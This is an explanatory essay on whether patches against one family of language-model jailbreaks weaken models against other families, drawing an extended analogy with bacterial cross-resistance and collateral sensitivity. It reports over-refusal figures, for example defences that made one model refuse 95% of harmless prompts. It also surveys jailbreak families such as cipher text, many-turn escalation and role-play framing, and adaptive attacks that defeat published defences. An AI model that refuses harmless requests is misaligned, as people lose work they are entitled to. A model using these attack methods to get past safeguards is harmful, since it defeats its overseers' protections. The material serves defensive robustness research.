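# Whether defences against one kind of jailbreak create new weaknesses to others

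## What does it mean for a jailbreak defence to create a blind spot?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies it as an attack by the model's user against the restrictions on what the model may output. Developers respond to a known jailbreak with a patch, such as a new filter or more training, and then check whether that jailbreak still works. This check does not measure the model's resistance to other jailbreaks, which the patch may have strengthened, weakened or left unchanged. People use "blind spot" to mean several of these results at once.

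Jailbreaks are still a practical problem in 2026, but some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in its weakest field, and no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required between two models released six months apart.

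### Jailbreak families and the places to defend

Jailbreaks that work by the same means form a family. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, sort the published attacks into seven, which in plain terms are:

- machine-optimised strings, which a search program adjusts using signals such as the probabilities that a model assigns to words;
- small disturbances of the text, such as altered order or spacing, that a person can still read through;
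- requests that a second language model writes and keeps refining;
- many-turn conversation, which approaches the forbidden matter gradually;
- disguised text, such as a cipher or a language that safety training hardly covered;
- framing and persuasion, where the request arrives as fiction, role-play or a legitimate-looking task;
- templates, meaning stock prompts that a program varies automatically.

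Jailbreak families overlap. A many-turn conversation, for example, can also contain disguised text. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates how an attacker searches for a prompt from how the prompt packages the request, so every attack has a position on two scales. Researchers who report results by family therefore have to choose where to draw the lines, and a different choice would give somewhat different numbers.

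Xu and colleagues list five places where a defence can act. An input filter screens the user's message before the model processes it. The system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, can include a reminder to refuse harmful requests however the user phrases them. Retraining changes the model's parameters. While the model computes its answer, software can monitor or steer the activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network, or bias the choice of the next word. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

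Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count six places, because they separate guards that block a text from steps that rewrite it. This distinction matters for blind spots because a filter that can only block leaves the model behind it unchanged, so it cannot make any attack more successful. A defence that rewrites messages, adds instructions or retrains the model affects every later request, and could make attacks more or less successful.

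Commercial systems mix these types. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Anthropic in which a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input) screens all traffic. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model.

### Counting successes and their cost

The basic measurement is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. It depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Luo and Han count an attack on a request as successful if any of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. By that rule, harmful requests with no jailbreak had an ASR of 58% against Vicuna, an older open model, with five attempts each and 98% with eighty.

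Whether a defence counts as creating a blind spot also depends on how researchers judge whether an answer is harmful. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) scored the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in two ways. A rule that searched for stock refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 40.8%, while a language model that judged the content gave 18.4%. Part of the gap arose because the rule recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 refusals with curly ones as successful attacks.

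How well a defence appears to work also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Many developers test a defence against a fixed collection of old jailbreaks. An adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence being tested, usually shows the defence to be much weaker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, distinguish attackers who do not know of the defence, those who know that some defence is present, and those who know its exact rule. They test only the first kind, which is common in this literature and limits what can be concluded from a low attack success rate.

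A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the usual side effect of stronger defences, and it should be measured separately because it indicates little about robustness. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered toxic ones harmfully. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures.

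Ordinary test questions can fail to show that a defence makes a model refuse harmless requests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two prompt-based defences caused refusals on fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals by about 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of harmless questions worded to resemble dangerous ones.

### The vulnerability profile

A single ASR describes one attack on one model. To see what a patch does elsewhere, a tester needs the whole list of a model's success rates, one for each jailbreak family. That list is the model's vulnerability profile. For a model M and k families it is a vector:

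v(M) = (a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

where each a is the ASR of one family. Niloy and Rahaman supply a real one for Phi-4, an open Microsoft model: 0% for direct requests, 6% for role-play, 32% for hypothetical framing, 0% for attempts to override the model's instructions and 62% for disguised text. (Their judge was lenient and counted partly harmful answers.) The average is 20%, a number that describes none of the five.

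Averages can hide even more when used to compare models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, two 2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had nearly the same mean ASR across 13 attacks, 23.2% and 23.6%. But a template-based attack succeeded 1% of the time against Claude and 64% against Gemini, while an attack that rewrites and reframes the request succeeded 79.5% of the time against Claude and 27% against Gemini. A developer who copied the other's patches would have worked on the wrong weaknesses.

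Newer models, too, resist some attacks better than others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the strongest attack differed from one target to the next. Fixed text disguises hardly ever worked on the two Anthropic models, while three attack families built on feedback or persuasion produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 97% of those against Fable 5. *MMJailBench* (2026) describes distinct "vulnerability signatures" in models that also accept images. Rewording the prompt changed the success rate by more than 80 points on some of these models, while others were more sensitive to the medium that carried the instruction.

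A defence, in these terms, is an operation on the whole vector. The idea comes from Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, who treat a defence d as something that turns a model M into a new model M_d and then compare every entry before and after. Their entries are risks to safety, fairness and privacy, but the arithmetic carries over to jailbreak families without trouble:

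Δ = v(M_d) − v(M)

The usual test of a patch measures only the entry of Δ for the family the developer had in mind, but blind spots, in any sense of the phrase, concern the other entries.

### What can follow a patch

Suppose that a developer wants to stop machine-optimised strings and has two candidate patches, A and B. The success rates below are invented.

| Family | Undefended | After patch A | After patch B |
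|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised strings (the target) | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Disguised text | 40% | 20% | 55% |
| Many-turn conversation | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two patches look the same when tested only on the jailbreak they target. Patch A also lowers the success rate of disguised text, from 40% in the undefended model to 20%, although it wasn't designed to stop it. This effect is called cross-protection. Patch B raises that rate to 55%, which is a created weakness. Many-turn conversation works as well as it did before under either patch, so it is a remaining gap.

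Whether a defence has created a blind spot depends on how the model compares with the undefended one. If a later patch raised the ASR for disguised text from 20% back up to 35%, some of the cross-protection would be gone, but the model would still be better off than with no defence. Small rises also need caution. When Niloy and Rahaman put a rewriting step in front of the open model Mistral-7B, its measured ASR rose from 50% to 60%, but the test had only 20 prompts, so the change was from 10 successes to 12. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models with the same training recipe can differ in which attacks work on them, so a before-and-after difference needs a careful test before anyone attributes it to the patch.

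A fourth outcome is that attackers shift their attempts to a family whose success rate has not changed. The profile does not show this shift, but the number of successful attacks depends on both the profile and what attackers choose to try. If attackers make wᵢ attempts with family i, the expected number of successes is the sum of wᵢaᵢ over all families. Suppose they make 100 attempts on the undefended model, 60 with optimised strings and 20 with each of the other two families. They succeed 42 + 8 + 10 = 60 times. If they kept the same mix of attempts, patch A would cut this to 6 + 4 + 10 = 20. But if they notice that the strings now rarely work, and make 80 attempts by many-turn conversation and 10 with each of the others, they succeed 1 + 2 + 40 = 43 times.

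Many-turn successes rose from 10 to 40 because attempts rose from 20 to 80, while the success rate stayed at 50%. An analyst with only a log of incidents could easily conclude that the patch had weakened the model against many-turn attacks. Attackers also move between models. FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others, so it judges the security of the whole field by the weakest model an attacker can reach.

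In everyday use, "blind spot" can mean a gap that a defence left open, a weakness that it created, or a shift in attackers' effort. People mix these up because in all three cases an outsider sees the developer fix one thing and harm arrive by another route. Researchers also use the term for an oversight by the tester. Xu and colleagues write of "blind spots" in evaluations that rely on a single metric, and Meng and colleagues apply the phrase to tests that ignore side effects.

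The distinction determines what a developer should do next. If a gap remains, the developer can keep the existing patch and add coverage. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers checked questions and answers separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found attacks whose harm was clear only when someone read the two together. They replaced the input classifier with one that follows the whole exchange, after which human testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query.

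When a patch creates a weakness, the developer has to revise the patch, withdraw it or accept the trade-off. Accepting it can make sense, because an attacker who is free to choose will use the family with the highest success rate, and in the invented example that rate falls from 70% to 55% even under patch B. Patch A is still the better choice because it lowers that rate to 50%. If attackers only shift their effort to another family, the developer has no reason to change the patch. But the developer has overestimated its benefit, and should watch what attackers actually attempt and work next on the family with the highest success rate, even if few people used it before.

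We need evidence on how a patch against one jailbreak family changes a model's vulnerability to the others, and on whether several defences work better than one, either at the same time (stacking) or in turn (rotation). Microbiologists have studied a similar problem in bacteria for decades, with antibiotics in place of jailbreak families. They have found that resistance to one antibiotic can extend to a second (cross-resistance) or can make the second work better (collateral sensitivity). Doctors have also tried giving antibiotics together and in alternation, so their field is a good place to look for both methods and warnings.

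## When bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic, what happens to the others?

Microbiologists usually express resistance as a concentration. An antibiotic's minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) for a strain is the lowest concentration that stops the strain from growing, so a higher MIC means more resistance. To find it, a laboratory puts the same number of bacteria on a series of plates, each with twice as much antibiotic as the last, and looks the next day for the weakest dose that left no growth. Because the doses double at each step, researchers compare MICs on a base-2 logarithmic scale:

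C = log₂(MIC for the resistant strain / MIC for its ancestor)

Suppose a strain has become resistant to drug 1, and a laboratory tests it on drug 2. If the MIC of drug 2 has risen from 2 to 8 milligrams per litre, C is +2 and the strain has cross-resistance. If the MIC has fallen from 2 to 0.5, C is −2 and the strain has collateral sensitivity. When C is close to zero, microbiologists call the pair neutral. A list of C values, one for each drug, is the bacterial counterpart of Δ, the list of changes that a patch makes to a model's vulnerability profile.

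A twofold change in MIC is weak evidence by itself because single readings vary. Nichol, Rutter and colleagues measured every MIC three times for *Antibiotic collateral sensitivity is contingent on the repeatability of evolution* (2019), and about 14% of the single readings differed from their best estimate. Some researchers prefer finer measures, such as the concentration that cuts growth by 50% or 90%, and compare them in the same way.

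Shapiro (2019), in *mSphere of Influence*, credits the microbiologists Szybalski and Bryson with first describing collateral sensitivity, in 1952. The sensitivity is genetic, so bacteria pass it on to their descendants. Roemhild and Andersson (2021), in *Mechanisms and therapeutic potential of collateral sensitivity to antibiotics*, distinguish it from synergy, in which two drugs work unusually well as a mixture without any mutation in the bacteria.

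### The standard experiment

To find out how resistance to drug 1 changes the effect of drug 2, researchers divide one ancestral strain into several separate cultures, or lineages, and grow each in drug 1. Every day or so, they take bacteria from the highest concentration that still allowed growth and move them to a fresh series of concentrations. Once each lineage resists drug 1, though not necessarily through the same mutations, the researchers measure how well drug 2 works on it. They often run the experiment in the other direction too, because resistance to drug 2 may not change the effect of drug 1 in the same way.

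Researchers have to choose how many lineages to grow, for how long, and how large a change to count as an effect. For *Systematic mapping of antibiotic cross-resistance and collateral sensitivity with chemical genetics* (2024), Sakenova, Cacace and colleagues grew 12 lineages per drug for up to about 50 generations. They counted an effect if the concentration that blocks 90% of growth more than doubled, or fell by more than half, in even one lineage. With a stricter rule or fewer lineages, they would have found fewer effects.

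The experiment also needs a control for poor growth, because resistance mutations often slow a bacterium's growth, and a strain that grows badly everywhere can look sensitive to every drug. Lázár, Singh and colleagues (2013), in *Bacterial evolution of antibiotic hypersensitivity*, therefore grew ten lineages without antibiotics, measured how every resistant lineage grew in drug-free liquid, and counted a sensitivity only if it was larger than the growth defect would predict.

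### Why one mutation affects several drugs

Many antibiotics have to get inside the cell and stay there long enough to act. Bacteria have efflux pumps, proteins that expel harmful molecules, and one pump can expel many unrelated drugs. The main one in *Escherichia coli*, the gut bacterium that most of these experiments use, is AcrAB–TolC. The gene *marR* limits the number of these pumps, so a mutation that breaks *marR* gives the cell more of them. A bacterium that gains this mutation while exposed to one antibiotic will also expel others it has never encountered. Shared pumps are a common cause of cross-resistance between drugs of different chemical classes.

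The best-understood case of collateral sensitivity involves the same pump, AcrAB–TolC. Aminoglycosides, a class of antibiotics that includes gentamicin and kanamycin, can enter the cell only with the help of the proton motive force. This is the difference in charge and acidity across the cell's inner membrane, which the cell uses as a source of energy. Mutations in *trkH*, the gene for a protein that carries potassium into the cell, lower the proton motive force, so less aminoglycoside gets in and the bacterium becomes mildly resistant. But the pump runs on the same force, so it weakens and other antibiotics build up inside the cell. The pump does not protect against aminoglycosides, so weakening it does not harm the bacterium while an aminoglycoside is the only threat.

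Lázár and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They sequenced 14 aminoglycoside-resistant strains and found that all had at least one mutation likely to affect the charge across the membrane; 64% had one in *trkH*. They then put a single *trkH* mutation into ordinary *E. coli*. The mutation made the bacteria mildly resistant to aminoglycosides but sensitive to other classes of antibiotic. It also weakened their membrane charge and caused a fluorescent dye to build up inside them, which suggests they were pumping less out. The researchers also gave bacteria extra copies of the pump's genes. This made ordinary cells strongly resistant to four antibiotics but helped mutants with a weak membrane charge much less. These results are good evidence that the mutation causes the sensitivity.

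Other cases involve enzymes rather than pumps. Nitrofurantoin is inactive until bacterial enzymes convert it to a toxic form, and Roemhild and Andersson describe mutations that protect against another antibiotic, mecillinam, but also increase production of one of those enzymes. They also describe a change to a single building block of an enzyme that destroys antibiotics. The change raised the MIC of mecillinam 50-fold and lowered that of a related drug, cefotaxime, 20-fold, probably because no one shape of the enzyme can bind both drugs well. Collateral sensitivity more often has a smaller effect, changing the MIC less than fivefold.

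One mutation can make a bacterium more resistant to some antimicrobials and more vulnerable to others. Mutations that disable the gene *marR* give cross-resistance to many antibiotics, but *Evolutionary trajectory of bacterial resistance to antibiotics and antimicrobial peptides* links such mutations to a more negative charge on the cell's surface, which makes the bacterium more vulnerable to some positively charged antimicrobial peptides (small proteins that kill microbes).

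### Mapping the pairs

In 2013, two groups moved from studying single cases to mapping many drugs at once. Imamovic and Sommer (2013), in *Use of collateral sensitivity networks to design drug cycling protocols*, evolved *E. coli* strains that were each resistant to one of 23 clinically used antibiotics, then measured how each strain responded to the others. They found a dense network of collateral sensitivities and proposed using it to choose which drugs doctors should alternate.

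Lázár and colleagues grew ten lineages of bacteria in a fixed low dose of each antibiotic, 240 lineages in all, and ran a second experiment with rising doses of 12 of the drugs. The results of the two experiments matched for 85% of the interactions. In at least 35% of the drug pairs, resistance to at least one of the drugs made the bacteria more sensitive to the other, an effect called collateral sensitivity. Aminoglycosides were involved in 44% of those interactions. No pair of drugs that attack the same part of the cell showed the effect. The 35% figure depends partly on the method, because the group measured growth in low doses of each drug and could detect effects that an ordinary MIC test would miss.

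Later maps of *E. coli* did not agree well. Sakenova and colleagues compared four laboratory studies and found 91 drug pairs that at least two of them had tested. The results matched for only 30 pairs, 20 of which were "neutral". For another 56, one study reported an effect and another reported none. Only five pairs had directly opposite results, with cross-resistance in one study and collateral sensitivity in another. Sakenova and colleagues think that most of the disagreements are missed effects. An experiment with a few lineages samples only a few of the mutations that could have produced resistance.

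The method used by Sakenova and colleagues starts from the mutations. Other researchers had already measured how well *E. coli* strains, each missing a different gene, grew in each of 40 antibiotics. If losing certain genes helps the bacterium survive both drug 1 and drug 2, mutations that evolve under drug 1 will probably protect against drug 2 as well. If the losses that help under drug 1 are harmful under drug 2, collateral sensitivity is more likely. Sakenova and colleagues turned these comparisons into a score, using only the genes with the strongest effects, and set its cut-offs with the help of drug pairs from the older studies.

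The score classified 404 drug pairs as cross-resistant, 267 as collaterally sensitive and 169 as neutral. It deliberately favours cross-resistance, because cross-resistant cells in a mixed population would survive the second drug and take over. A pair therefore counts as collaterally sensitive only if some genes have strongly opposite effects on the response to the two drugs and none have similar effects.

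The group checked the inferences by running the standard experiment on 70 pairs, and confirmed 64. The score had contradicted an earlier report for 21 of the 70, and the new result matched the score for 18 of those. That is impressive, but the test was easy to pass, because a single lineage out of 12 was enough to confirm an effect. The score also comes from strains with missing genes, and short experiments mostly produce mutations that disable genes, so the two methods favour the same kind of resistance. When the group ran the experiment for 100 generations on 14 of the pairs, 11 agreed with the score, and collateral sensitivity had become less common.

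### One drug pair with three outcomes

Of the 38 cross-resistant pairs that Sakenova and colleagues tested, 11 also had lineages in which the second drug worked better. Results were most divided for tetracycline and azithromycin, two antibiotics that block protein production. The group evolved 12 lineages from the same ancestor under tetracycline, then tested them on azithromycin. Four had become more resistant to azithromycin, six had become more sensitive to it and two showed no clear change.

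Sequencing showed that the lineages had become resistant in different ways:

| What changed | Effect on tetracycline | Effect on azithromycin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *marR* stopped working, so the cell had more pumps | The cell expels more of it | The cell expels more of it | Cross-resistance |
| Genes that build the outer membrane stopped working | Less gets in | More gets in | Collateral sensitivity |
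| Part of the ribosome, tetracycline's target, changed shape | It acts less well on its target | Little or none | Neutral |

In the middle row, the same membrane damage keeps tetracycline out and lets azithromycin in, because the two drugs enter by different routes. Tetracycline mostly passes through a channel protein, OmpF, and the damaged membrane contains less of it. Azithromycin can seep through the membrane itself, more easily when the membrane is less polar. Strains that lack only OmpF resist tetracycline without becoming sensitive to azithromycin, which supports this account.

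The results also changed over time. As most lineages became more resistant to tetracycline, their response to azithromycin moved back towards neutral. In one of them, a mutation with a milder effect replaced one that caused strong sensitivity. Three lineages stayed sensitive to azithromycin, but they had evolved only low resistance to tetracycline. Testing the 12 lineages on another day would have given different counts, and an experiment with only two of them could have produced any of the three outcomes.

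### What bacteria from patients show

All of these maps come from bacteria that evolved in laboratories. Tandar, Zwep and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical prevalence of collateral sensitivity*, looked instead at routine hospital tests: about five million samples of 30 species, with MICs for 86 antibiotics. Hospitals rarely know a strain's ancestor, so the group could not compare a resistant strain with its parent. For each species they took an antibiotic B, divided the strains into those with a high MIC for B and those with a low one, usually at the median, and compared the two groups' average MICs for another antibiotic, A:

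φ = mean log₂(MIC of A, strains with high MIC for B) − mean log₂(MIC of A, strains with low MIC for B)

A negative φ means that strains resistant to B tend to be more sensitive to A. The group counted an effect only if it was statistically significant and φ was at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about a 1.4-fold difference in the MIC. They call effects with a positive φ "collateral resistance".

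Of 12,024 combinations of a species and two antibiotics, 364 (3.0%) showed collateral sensitivity and 5,044 (about 42%) showed collateral resistance. Most of the sensitivities appeared in only one species. Only six drug pairs showed collateral sensitivity in as many as four species, and three of the six involved strains that could be inhibited only by a high concentration of colistin, an antibiotic that attacks the outer membrane. Laboratory work has traced that sensitivity to the loss of a layer of the membrane, which lets other drugs in more easily.

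Collateral resistance was therefore about 14 times as common as collateral sensitivity in the hospital data, but cross-resistance was only about 1.5 times as common in the map by Sakenova and colleagues. Much of this gap probably exists because the two studies measured different things.

A laboratory lineage has been exposed to one drug, but a hospital strain may descend from bacteria exposed to many, and it can acquire resistance genes from other bacteria, sometimes several at once. If it resists drugs A and B for unrelated reasons, so that neither resistance caused the other, it has co-resistance. Tandar and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish this from true cross-resistance, so they use "collateral resistance" for both.

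Co-resistance can also hide collateral sensitivity. Imagine a mutation that protects against B and halves the MIC of A, so that on its own it would give a φ of −1. Now suppose that half of the B-resistant strains also carry an unrelated gene that raises the MIC of A 16-fold, or four doublings, while only a tenth of the other strains carry it. On average the gene adds 2 to the first group and 0.4 to the second, so φ becomes −1 + 2 − 0.4 = +0.6. The analysis would record a real collateral sensitivity as collateral resistance. (These numbers are invented.)

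Averaging can also hide effects in the hospital study. If hospital strains resisted tetracycline through the same mixture of mutations as the 12 laboratory lineages, the cross-resistant and sensitive strains would partly cancel out. The hospital study can find only effects that most resistant strains of a species share, whereas Sakenova and colleagues could confirm an effect from a single lineage.

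But some of the gap seems to be biological. For *Evolutionary trajectories determine feasibility of collateral sensitivity-based antibiotic treatment strategies* (2025), Chauhan, Enkvist and colleagues built 13 strains of *E. coli*, each with one resistance mutation, most of them common in patients, and tested them on 23 antibiotics. They found 38 cases of increased resistance and only two of collateral sensitivity, both weak. The 38 include resistance to the drugs that the mutations are known for, so comparing the two counts exaggerates how often resistance spread to other drugs. Still, collateral sensitivity was almost absent even though these strains had no unrelated resistance genes.

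The same group then looked at the well-known laboratory result that *E. coli* resistant to ciprofloxacin often becomes sensitive to gentamicin. They built strains with all 64 possible combinations of six mutations that commonly make patients' *E. coli* resistant to ciprofloxacin, and none was sensitive to gentamicin. When they let resistance evolve in the laboratory instead, 43 of 150 samples became sensitive. The sensitivity came from damage to other genes, which also slowed growth. The sensitive strains took about 34 minutes to double in number, compared with 23 for the rest. After 100 generations without antibiotics, 15 of the 30 lineages grown from the sensitive strains were growing faster, and nine of those 15 had lost some or all of their sensitivity. In a set of 835 genomes from patients, mutations in these genes were no more common among ciprofloxacin-resistant strains than among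 other strains.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that small laboratory cultures are part of the reason. Mutations that disable a gene are roughly a thousand times as frequent as the precise changes that alter a drug's target. A small culture may contain only the gene-disabling mutations, and its slow-growing mutants face little competition. In a large population, rarer mutations that slow growth less also appear and outcompete the others. The map by Sakenova and colleagues, which is based on strains with missing genes, probably overstates collateral sensitivity for a similar reason.

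This can't be the whole explanation. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another common cause of hospital infections, eight of nine laboratory lineages became sensitive to gentamicin as they evolved resistance to ciprofloxacin, with less harm to their growth. Yet Tandar and colleagues did not find sensitivity to aminoglycosides, the class that includes gentamicin, among ciprofloxacin-resistant strains of that species from patients. The true ratio in patients is probably lower than 14 to 1, because co-resistance inflates that figure, but the engineered *E. coli* strains suggest that it is well above 1.5 to 1.

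### Does the same drug give the same result twice?

The tetracycline lineages raise a problem for using these maps to choose a second drug, because a patient's infection evolves only once and may not follow the path seen in the laboratory. Nichol and colleagues measured how often this happens by evolving 60 lineages of *E. coli* under the antibiotic cefotaxime and testing them all on eight others. Collateral sensitivity was rare. It was most common with a combination of ticarcillin and clavulanate, but appeared in only one lineage in 30 even then. Cross-resistance to two of the eight drugs was almost universal.

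For some drugs, the outcome depended on the mutation. Among the 12 lineages the group sequenced, one had a particular change in an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics and became more sensitive to three of the other drugs. Four more lineages had different changes at the same position in the enzyme, and none of them became more sensitive to those drugs.

Experiments with few lineages can miss a rare effect or make a common one look universal. If one lineage in 30 becomes sensitive, an experiment with 12 lineages has about a two-thirds chance of finding no sensitive ones. If three in four become sensitive, an experiment with four lineages has about a 32% chance of finding that all four do, and researchers could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the effect always occurs.

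Nichol and colleagues also built a model to estimate how misleading a small experiment can be. It uses measured growth rates for *E. coli* with every combination of four mutations in one resistance gene, under each of 15 related antibiotics. A simulated population starts with none of the mutations and changes one at a time, choosing at random among the changes that improve growth, until no single change would help. Of 225 ordered drug pairs, 28 always gave collateral sensitivity, 94 always gave cross-resistance, and 88 could give either. The group then simulated running each experiment once and picking a pair that looked collaterally sensitive. When the first drug was used again, the chance that it would produce cross-resistance to the second was 0.513. This is not an estimate for antibiotics in general, because the model covers one gene and one family of drugs and leaves out most of what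 happens in a real population, but it does show that a single run can be a poor guide to the result of the next.

The effects also vary in *Enterococcus faecalis*, a gut bacterium that can infect the heart and urinary tract. Maltas and Wood (2019), in *Pervasive and diverse collateral sensitivity profiles inform optimal strategies*, evolved four lineages under each of 15 antibiotics and tested one strain from each lineage on all 15, making 900 measurements. Excluding tests on the drug each strain had evolved under, 73% of the measurements showed a significant increase in resistance or sensitivity. Four lineages that evolved without antibiotics showed no significant changes, so the changes in the others were not random drift. All four strains that evolved under daptomycin resisted it strongly, but their responses to ceftriaxone differed: two were cross-resistant, one was sensitive and one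 had hardly changed.

The results still followed some patterns. On average, strains that had evolved under the same drug resembled each other more than strains that had evolved under different drugs, and drugs that work in similar ways produced similar profiles. Every strain that evolved under ciprofloxacin became more resistant to ceftriaxone, and drugs that attack the cell wall repeatedly made the bacteria sensitive to rifampicin. *Impaired Membrane Energetics Underlies Collateral Sensitivity to Amphenicols During Meropenem Resistance Evolution* (2026) reports another repeatable case, in which *E. coli* lineages with quite different resistance mutations all became sensitive to amphenicols, the class that includes chloramphenicol. Researchers can therefore predict collateral effects for some pairs of drugs, but only after repeating the experiments enough times to identify those pairs.

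A result that holds across many mutants can still fail when the conditions change. Mandt, Luth and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse evolutionary pathways challenge the use of collateral sensitivity as a strategy*, studied the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*, which is not a bacterium but evolves drug resistance in much the same way. Eight of their mutant lines were at least ten times as resistant as normal parasites to DSM265, an experimental malaria drug. A second compound against the same enzyme was between 1.3 and 12 times more effective on all eight lines than on normal parasites. If every way of resisting the first drug made the second one more effective, parasites exposed to both should have been unable to evolve resistance.

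The group exposed three cultures of normal parasites to both compounds at once. Resistance took longer to appear than with either compound alone, but after 63 to 73 days two of the three cultures contained parasites that resisted both. In one culture the parasites had extra copies of the gene for the enzyme. In the other they had a mutation that none of the eight lines carried. It made them 16 to 20 times as resistant to DSM265 and four to six times as resistant to the second compound. In a four-week competition these mutants grew as well as normal parasites. The eight lines were a poor guide to this outcome because none had evolved under both compounds, so nothing had selected for a mutation that protects against both.

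## How far does the comparison with bacteria hold for language models?

In a comparison between jailbreaks and antibiotic resistance, either the model or the attack can represent the bacterium. An outcome that is good for the developer in one version is bad in the other.

| | The model is the bacterium | The attack is the bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| The drugs are | Jailbreak families | Defences |
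| A resistance mutation is | A patch | A change that gets the attack past a defence |
| Cross-resistance means | A patch against one family also protects against another (good for the developer) | One change gets past several defences (bad for the developer) |
| Collateral sensitivity means | A patch against one family helps another to succeed, which is a created weakness (bad for the developer) | Getting past one defence makes the attack easier for another to catch (good for the developer) |
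| The cost of resistance is | Over-refusal and lost usefulness | More work for the attacker, or worse answers |
| It suits questions about | How a patch changes the vulnerability profile | Stacking and rotation |

The comparison is easy to misapply because doctors want to kill bacteria, while developers want to protect their models. Doctors who alternate antibiotics hope for collateral sensitivity, in which bacteria that become resistant to one drug become more vulnerable to another. The same effect in a patched model is a problem for its developer, because the defence against one kind of jailbreak has made the model more vulnerable to another.

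### Shared mechanisms and different paths

In bacteria, one pump can expel many drugs, so one mutation can protect against all of them. Patches to language models can also be broad or narrow, depending on what they act on. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences on seven models. One defence, a filter that blocks improbable text, is useful against machine-optimised strings because they tend to look like gibberish. It did not reduce the success of the six attacks in the study, most likely because attackers now write readable prompts.

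The same history fits the comparison if the attack is the bacterium. The gibberish that got these strings past a model's safety training also made them easy for a filter to spot, which is reasonably close to collateral sensitivity. Attackers then found readable prompts that could get past both the safety training and the filter. Similarly, malaria parasites exposed to two compounds at once evolved a mutation that protected them against both.

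The causes are harder to establish in language models. Microbiologists could introduce a single mutation into ordinary *E. coli* and see the sensitivity appear, but *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Field and Casper) describes the mechanisms behind jailbreaks as poorly understood.

Side effects also depend on how the resistance came about. *E. coli* lineages that became resistant to tetracycline through different mutations responded to azithromycin in opposite ways. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) reports a similar difference between two kinds of safety retraining in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Training on pairs of better and worse answers cut a measure of privacy leaks by 33.5%, while training the model to unlearn harmful knowledge raised it by more than 200%. Privacy leaks are not a type of jailbreak, but the result shows that a patch's side effects depend on more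 than what it targets.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) gives an example closer to jailbreaks. It compares two defences for AI agents (models that can use software tools), both of which learn from past failures. One only revises a general policy, while the other can also add rules to a gate that blocks fixed patterns. The defence with the gate did better against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 12.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the policy alone. The gate had handled many of the simple failures, which left fewer chances to improve the policy in general ways.

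### The cost of resistance

Resistance mutations often slow a bacterium's growth. Similarly, a defence against jailbreaks may make a model less useful, because the model refuses harmless requests or does its ordinary work less well. Mai and colleagues measured both effects by giving each model 570 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and 500 prompts that sound dangerous but are labelled "harmless" or "controversial". Five of their results show how much the loss of usefulness varied.

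| Model and defence | Correct answers, before and after | False refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with specially tuned text added to each prompt | 31% → 2% | 46% → 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the same method | 77% → 80% | 9% → 6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a reminder to answer responsibly | 77% → 82% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama 3, retrained on artificial safety examples | 66% → 62% | 19% → 95% |
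| Mistral 7B v0.2, retrained to unlearn harmful knowledge | 18% → 50% | 7% → 42% |

Defences with severe side effects did not always protect the model. Retraining made Llama 3 refuse almost every prompt in the second test, yet its average attack success rate rose slightly, from a level that was already below 5%. The method that ruined Llama 2's score, however, protected GPT-4 without harming it on either measure.

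Some of these figures exaggerate what the models lost or gained. Guessing among four options would give a score of about 25%, so Llama 2 cannot have dropped to 2% just by forgetting the answers. It must mostly have failed to answer in the required format. Mistral improved largely because retraining made it better at following that format. Half of the 500 prompts were "controversial", so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The models are also old, and the survey *SoK* reports that newer ones have much stronger built-in safety training than those on which researchers first studied many attacks and defences.

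This drawback can mislead testers in both fields, but in opposite directions. They can mistake slow growth in a bacterium for collateral sensitivity, and constant refusal in a model for cross-protection.

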